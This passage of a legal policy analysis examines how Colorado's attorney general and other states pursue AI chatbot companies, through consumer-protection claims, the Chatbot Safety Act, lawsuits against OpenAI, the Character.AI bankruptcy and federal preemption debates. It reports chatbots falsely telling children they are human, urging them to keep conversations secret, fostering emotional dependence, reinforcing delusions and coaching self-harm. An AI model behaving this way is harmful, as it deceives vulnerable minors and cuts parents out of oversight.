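For a defect claim, a court must first decide whether software that produces conversation is a product. If it is, a Colorado court would weigh the risks of the design against its benefits. The state's best evidence might be a rival chatbot that reliably tells children it is an AI, because that would show that a safer design was practical. Defect and failure-to-warn claims normally require proof that the defect or missing warning caused an injury. These claims usually belong to the injured child's family, so an attorney general would be more likely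 to use the same facts in a consumer-protection case.

In that case, the false claim to be human would be easier to challenge than the request for secrecy. The claim misstates what the product is, so proof of recklessness would be enough. Because no employee wrote the sentence, the state would need test results, user complaints or internal messages showing that the company knew its chatbot said such things, or consciously ignored the possibility. The request for secrecy is not a false statement, so the state would have to argue that it was unfair or unconscionable, and would be safer proving actual knowledge.

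Privacy law is the worst fit. The main federal law on children's online privacy protects only those under 13, so this child is slightly too old to be covered. Colorado's privacy law has had extra protections for everyone under 18 since October 2025, but asking a child to keep a secret is not in itself a misuse of data. The state would have to show that the company misused the child's data, and that it knew or wilfully disregarded that the user was a minor.

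### The companies' defences

Companies can point to their safeguards. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI, besides limiting minors' use, has introduced mental health resources for users who mention self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations. These measures do not excuse earlier conduct, but they make it harder to show that a company is reckless now. Exaggerating them can also hurt a company, since false safety claims make for the simplest kind of deception case.

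Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces, or at least the user's right to receive it. The Supreme Court gave them some support in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors. It was more favourable to the states in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld age checks for websites with sexual material that is obscene for minors.

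Neither case involved a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The case concerns the suicide of a 14-year-old, which the attorneys general cite in the December letter. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision. The free-speech defence is strongest against an order restricting the subjects a chatbot may discuss, and much weaker when a company's product falsely tells a customer that it is human.

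The third defence is that the chatbot did not cause the harm. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, OpenAI argued that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that it had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. This defence could defeat a family's claim for damages, but it is weaker when Colorado seeks penalties for deception, because the state's attorney general does not have to prove causation.

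### Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act

Colorado's House Bill 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, makes some of these questions easier for the state. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May 2026. Its main requirements begin on 1 January 2027, eleven days before Weiser is due to become governor, so his successor as attorney general will do most of the enforcement.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires companies to estimate their users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, give the child or a parent control over privacy settings, and not offer rewards that encourage the child to keep using the chatbot. It must also take steps to prevent sexual content and simulated emotional dependence.

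Other duties protect users of any age. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI and have a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. They must not present its answers as those of a licensed professional. From July 2027 they must report annually to the attorney general's Department of Law, which will publish the reports, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The act and the December letter both cover warnings, reporting and age-appropriateness, but the act does not require independent audits or product recalls.

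Weiser's office chose to write rules for the act, though the legislature did not require it to. The office thought companies needed to know exactly what the law demanded, including what to put in the annual report, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published a draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October.

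The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would bar companies from relying only on the age a user types in, or from accepting only government identification as proof of age. Companies could not treat someone as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive age check. Minors' accounts would start with memory of earlier conversations switched off, and companies could not, by default, use minors' data for training.

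For minors, the AI disclosure would have to stay on the screen in type at least as large as any other text. A judge criticised a similar size rule for election deepfakes in California. Colorado would have a better argument for its rule, because the notice states a plain fact about a commercial product and does not interrupt a political message.

The draft rules also address the Denver example. To decide whether a company took "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the company had tested its safeguards against chatbots that suggest they are human or encourage minors to keep conversations secret. The state could then base much of its case on the company's testing records rather than on what executives knew about one conversation.

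Parents who campaigned for stronger protection think the act is too weak. It requires only "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and "reasonable" measures against other harms. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) quotes Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide after becoming addicted to social media, as saying the wording gave technology companies "a get-out-of-jail card". She and other parents fear that companies will decide for themselves what is feasible. They also complain that technology companies had more influence at the Capitol than parents did, and NPR has reported that Google helped shape the bill.

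The bill's sponsors replied that Colorado uses similar wording for landlords and for companies that hold consumers' data. Healthier Colorado, which led the campaign for the bill, called it the strongest such law in the country but said it had wanted more.

The draft rules address part of the parents' objection because a company could not simply declare a safeguard impossible. The department would consider whether other companies already use the safeguard, whether the company documented its tests and alternatives, and whether it could have changed the chatbot substantially or not released it. But the department would weigh these factors rather than treat them as fixed requirements, and a company could still dispute the result in court. Amending the act would give parents firmer protection.

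Weiser appeared beside the parents on 13 October, three weeks before the election, as they called for a stronger law. He said, "When we hear young people are struggling because they're feeling disconnected and lonely ..." In the remarks Wilson quotes, he does not mention the disputed wording or commit to a particular amendment. The parents were still hopeful about him as governor, partly because of his work on the states' social media case against Meta.

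### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

The next day, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. Colorado did not join them. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, while Kansas had signed neither letter to the chatbot companies.

*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be agreeable and imitate compassion. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, similar to the secrecy in the Denver example. OpenAI says ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many rival products lack.

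The states rely on consumer-protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that a company has endangered the health of residents generally. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can meet safety conditions, which goes well beyond the subject of the December letter. The nuisance claims may bring back the problem of proving causation, which a deception claim can avoid.

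Colorado did join another action on the same day. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy in October, and 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking the court to protect children and other consumers in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Colorado among them. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) links to a copy of the notice on the Colorado office's website, but that does not show that Colorado led the effort.

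The attorneys general worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors and obtain its users' private conversations. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. In November, Colorado joined a larger coalition that objected to the terms. According to Giella, the states said the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. An acquisition company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors had offered $10 million for the consumer platform and its data.

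Character Technologies said its privacy policy continued to protect users. The states replied that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. Unlike the recipients of a joint letter, the company needs a court's approval to proceed, so the attorneys general can ask a judge to refuse the sale or impose conditions.

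## Weiser's views on consumer protection and federal law

Weiser thinks the law should target the harm that AI causes, not AI itself. He has explained this view in his own name in two speeches, in testimony to Colorado legislators and in a letter to Congress. He also thinks that, ideally, Congress would write most of the rules and state attorneys general would enforce them. But he has repeatedly opposed federal bills to override state AI laws, objecting that they offered too little protection in return.

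### Regulating the harm

Weiser contrasted two approaches to new technology in a September 2024 speech at a conference on state privacy law, published as the Colorado Attorney General's *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (2024). Under the precautionary principle, which he associates with the European Union, regulators may restrict a technology because they are unsure what it will do. Under the harm principle, which he prefers, they ask whether its harms exceed its benefits. He wants legislators to check whether a general law already covers a problem before they write one specifically about AI.

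One of Weiser's examples is Citigroup, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered in 2023 to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian American credit applicants based on their surnames. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already prohibited this discrimination. A law against discrimination by AI would not have covered it, because the bank had used software but not AI.

A year later, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), Weiser added a hypothetical example of a poorly targeted AI law. The law would burden an AI assistant that helps low-income renters with complicated housing applications, but it would not cover an older program that screens the applicants with biased data and uses no AI.

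Weiser also prefers broad principles to detailed rules, which can go out of date as technology changes. His model is the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021, which gives people lasting rights over their personal data. But broad duties can be hard for small companies to interpret, while large companies can pay lawyers for advice. Weiser's office chose to write rules for the Chatbot Safety Act partly because it thought companies needed more certainty.

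Weiser would impose heavier duties on riskier AI systems. He thinks a grammar checker needs little oversight, but a system that makes credit or healthcare decisions without human involvement needs much more. He would place most duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems, because so much of the software that ordinary businesses use now includes AI.

Weiser criticised Colorado's 2024 AI Act because it required businesses that merely used AI to carry out potentially costly impact assessments. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he told a state Senate committee that start-ups should be exempt from these assessments and that legislators should delay the act by a year if they could not fix it in time.

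Weiser's call for transparency and testing dates to June 2023, when he and the attorneys general of Connecticut, Tennessee and Virginia led a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The 23 attorneys general who joined the comment wanted transparency, reliable testing, and government enforcement for high-risk uses, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023). They also saw benefits in outside audits. In March 2024, the agency published a nonbinding report that recommended independent audits of high-risk systems. It had received more than 1,400 comments, so little of the credit for that recommendation can go to the attorneys general.

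For most uses of AI, Weiser would rather act against companies that cause harm than impose paperwork on all of them in advance. He says his office enforces the Privacy Act this way and pursues wilful violators, not companies that make minor mistakes in good faith. Consumer-protection law suits this approach because it applies to any product and, in Colorado, mostly reaches companies that acted knowingly or recklessly. Its weakness in protecting children is that it usually applies only after someone has been hurt, and a penalty cannot undo the injury.

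### The election law and the chatbot letter

Colorado's election deepfake law, House Bill 24-1147, fits poorly with Weiser's first principle because it covers only fakes made with AI. Suppose a campaign worker splices two interviews by hand so that a candidate seems to admit taking bribes. The video could mislead voters as badly as an AI-generated one, but the law would not require a label. In his 2025 speech, Weiser cited the law as an example of how Colorado responds to emerging risks, and later said that rules on deepfakes should focus on the harm, "not the use of AI per se".

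By Weiser's own standard, legislators should have covered any realistic fabricated recording, however it was made. He could reply that AI has made convincing fakes cheap and quick to produce, so its use is a rough guide to where the danger lies. A wider law would also catch more of the selective editing that is common in political advertising, and would be harder to defend under the First Amendment. These are sensible reasons for a narrow law, but they do not make it consistent with his principle. As he describes it, the state's law on intimate images comes closer, because it covers nonconsensual images "including those generated by AI".

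In December 2025, Weiser signed a letter making 16 detailed demands of chatbot companies. Many of them match what he has wanted since 2023, including testing, transparency and outside audits, although the letter looks like a bigger departure because its demands apply only to AI. Most of the pressure also falls on developers, where he thinks it belongs. Some of the harms, such as software convincing a lonely teenager that it is human, hardly exist without AI, so rules against them are bound to be about AI.

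The demand for a permanent on-screen warning is harder to reconcile with his dislike of detailed rules. But the attorneys general were asking for voluntary commitments, and Weiser could not change the text he signed. The draft rules for the Chatbot Safety Act are better evidence of his views because his own office wrote them. They set a fixed minimum size for the AI notice but a flexible test for safeguards against emotional dependence. Weiser seems to treat his principles as a starting point and to accept more detail when children are at risk.

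### Two attempts at a moratorium

A moratorium that a House committee added to a budget bill in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making for ten years. Weiser and the attorneys general of Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led a letter from 40 attorneys general opposing it, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs* (2025). The coalition mainly objected that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

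Weiser gave more specific reasons in his September speech. He said that ten years was far too long and that the wording might let a company argue that any use of AI was exempt even from general laws. This could have seriously affected consumer protection, since a company accused of lying about a chatbot's safety might have tried to escape a deception case by arguing that its product was AI. Weiser also objected to hiding such an important measure in a large bill.

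But Weiser accepted that, on a charitable reading, the moratorium's supporters wanted states to pass general laws against harms such as unfair credit decisions instead of laws about AI, which is very close to his own first principle. He objected to the ban's length and wording, and to the lack of anything to replace what it removed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

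Supporters tried again that autumn, and Weiser sent congressional leaders his own letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, to add to the points his fellow attorneys general had made. The letter is undated, but he quotes his speech of 30 September 2025 and objects to President Trump's draft executive order, which became public in the second half of November. Weiser almost certainly wrote it between then and 11 December, when Trump signed the order.

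In the letter, Weiser told Congress that the best framework would, "in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards. He said the federal rules had to be "robust and protective". He had said much the same about data privacy in 2019, when he called a comprehensive federal law that attorneys general could enforce the "first best solution". In 2025, he told Colorado's legislators that state action on AI was second best.

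Congress left the second moratorium out of its annual defence bill. Trump's order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Weiser had already promised to sue if the administration withheld funds from Colorado, though he agreed that the state's 2024 AI Act, the administration's main example, needed to change. In July 2026 the administration was still citing Colorado's rules in a new proposal even though the state had repealed them, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

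### The case for one national law

There is a good case for preemption, and Weiser makes part of it himself. He warns that state laws could become a "patchwork quilt" of conflicting and costly duties. A chatbot company sells much the same product everywhere. If two states require different warnings, the company must build two versions or find one that satisfies both, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. A large state's rules can also govern products sold in other states, whose residents had no vote on them.

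Other attorneys general are less willing to give up state rules. California's Rob Bonta wants federal law on children's online safety to be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe*, 2026). States could then add stronger protections, but companies would still face rules that differ by state. Weiser's ideal would remove most of those differences, but states would be unable to act if Congress got the rules wrong.

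Colorado's 2024 AI act supports both sides of the debate over a single national law. It worried companies for two years, which is what advocates of a national law complain about, but the state repealed it without waiting for Congress.

### The KIDS Act

In May 2026 Weiser joined 43 other attorneys general in a letter opposing the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a House bill covering online obscenity, children's safety, social gaming and AI chatbots. Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the letter (NAAG, 2026).

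The bill would require platforms to switch off targeted, addictive feeds for minors by default and to give parents monitoring tools, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). It would also require age checks for "mature content" and action against cyberbullying, sexual exploitation and material that promotes self-harm. The bill might leave children better off in states without strong laws of their own.

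The State Attorneys General (2026) objected that the bill would override conflicting state laws in every area it covers while expressly rejecting a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. State attorneys general could bring some cases under the bill, but federal authorities could intervene in all of them. The chatbot rules would not cover chat functions that are "incidental" to a platform's "primary purpose", an exception a social network might use for its built-in chatbot.

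Weiser's decision to join the coalition against the KIDS Act is consistent with his letter to Congress. He would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules that attorneys general could enforce, and the coalition thought the act offered neither. His own statement, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser joins coalition opposing KIDS Act* (2026), was more sweeping. He said that efforts to preempt state oversight of technology companies over harm to children "are wrong and must be stopped", but he also asked Congress for meaningful measures that federal and state officials could both enforce.

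The joint letter supports state lawmaking more strongly than Weiser does in his own texts. The attorneys general praised states as "laboratories of democracy", and many of them supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care and let states keep passing similar protections. Weiser can support that bill without contradicting himself, since his letter to Congress allowed exceptions to preemption, but the bill still differs from the mostly uniform national system he called optimal.

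It is unclear whether the KIDS Act has progressed since the letter, but members of Congress have kept looking for a compromise on AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That would partly meet Weiser's objection to a ten-year ban.

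A Senate draft in September came closer to the bargain Weiser described. It would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). To meet Weiser's conditions, it would also have to give attorneys general a real role in enforcement.

Later that month, 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI quickly and preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry. One of them, Minnesota's Keith Ellison, said the legislation must not preempt state regulation at all (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Ellison and Weiser both want attorneys general to enforce federal rules, but Weiser is willing to give up most state rules in exchange for good federal ones.

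### Why Weiser compares AI with social media

Weiser often cites social media as a warning about AI. "For years, we failed to examine how social media impacted kids," he said in his 2025 speech, and he sees a similar danger in chatbots that imitate people. In his letter to Congress, he described meeting parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and chatbots, and whose message to legislators was "don't wait".

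He also blames Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress wanted to protect young internet companies that passively carried other people's words. Weiser argues that the law is too broad and outdated because platforms now use algorithms to choose and promote content. He cites *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that the law did not fully protect TikTok from a claim that it had recommended a dangerous viral challenge to a child who died.

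Weiser believed a badly written moratorium could give AI companies similar legal protection. In his letter to Congress, he warned of "immunity for those companies using AI to cause harm" and pointed out that Meta was using Section 230 to defend itself against the states. Section 230 itself may be less useful to a chatbot company, because it protects platforms from liability for information that someone else provides, and no other user writes the message when Character.AI tells a child to keep a secret.

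The history of Section 230 also counts against Weiser's ideal. If Congress preempted most state AI laws and then failed to update its framework, states would be stuck with it, much as they have been with Section 230. His preference for adaptable principles partly addresses this problem, because a broad duty stays useful longer than a detailed rule. Enforcement by attorneys general would also help, but they could enforce only the duties Congress had written.

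### The cases against Meta

The states' suit against Meta shows what Weiser's preferred kind of enforcement can achieve and how long it takes. Attorneys general began investigating in 2021. In October 2023 Weiser led the coalition that sued Meta in federal court, alleging that the company had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and had misled the public about the risks to children. The judge refused to dismiss key claims in 2025 and in June 2026 refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser issues statement at start of trial against Meta* (2026). The trial opened in Oakland in August, with lawyers from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the case for 29 states.

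On 26 August, little more than a week into the trial, Meta settled claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion in instalments over ten years, of which about $12.7 billion is guaranteed, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*. The rest depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar protections and paying matching sums. The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

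Colorado will receive close to $615 million over nine years, plus $11.4 million for separate claims over Facebook users' data, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). The state can spend the larger sum on services such as crisis services, after-school programmes and mental health care for young people, according to Wilson's *Colorado to get $615 million in settlement* (2026).

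Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check its compliance.

Weiser called these terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics worry for that reason that some of the concessions would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order imposed them. Weiser also welcomed what he called Meta's decision "to accept responsibility", but the company admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement leaves the main legal questions undecided, so a chatbot company facing similar claims could not be sure from this case what consumer-protection law requires of its design. Meta settled about five years after the investigation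 began, so a child who was 12 at the start was about 17 by the end.

The reported $942 million award against Meta comes from a separate New Mexico case that Colorado took no part in. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. Ortutay and Yu (2026) report in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* that a judge ordered Meta in August to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the judge had found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and rejected the company's Section 230 defence.

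An older federal law also limited what New Mexico won in its case against Meta. The judge ruled that the federal children's online privacy law barred him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13 to verify their ages. Meta has said it will appeal. New Mexico is not among the states in the August settlement.
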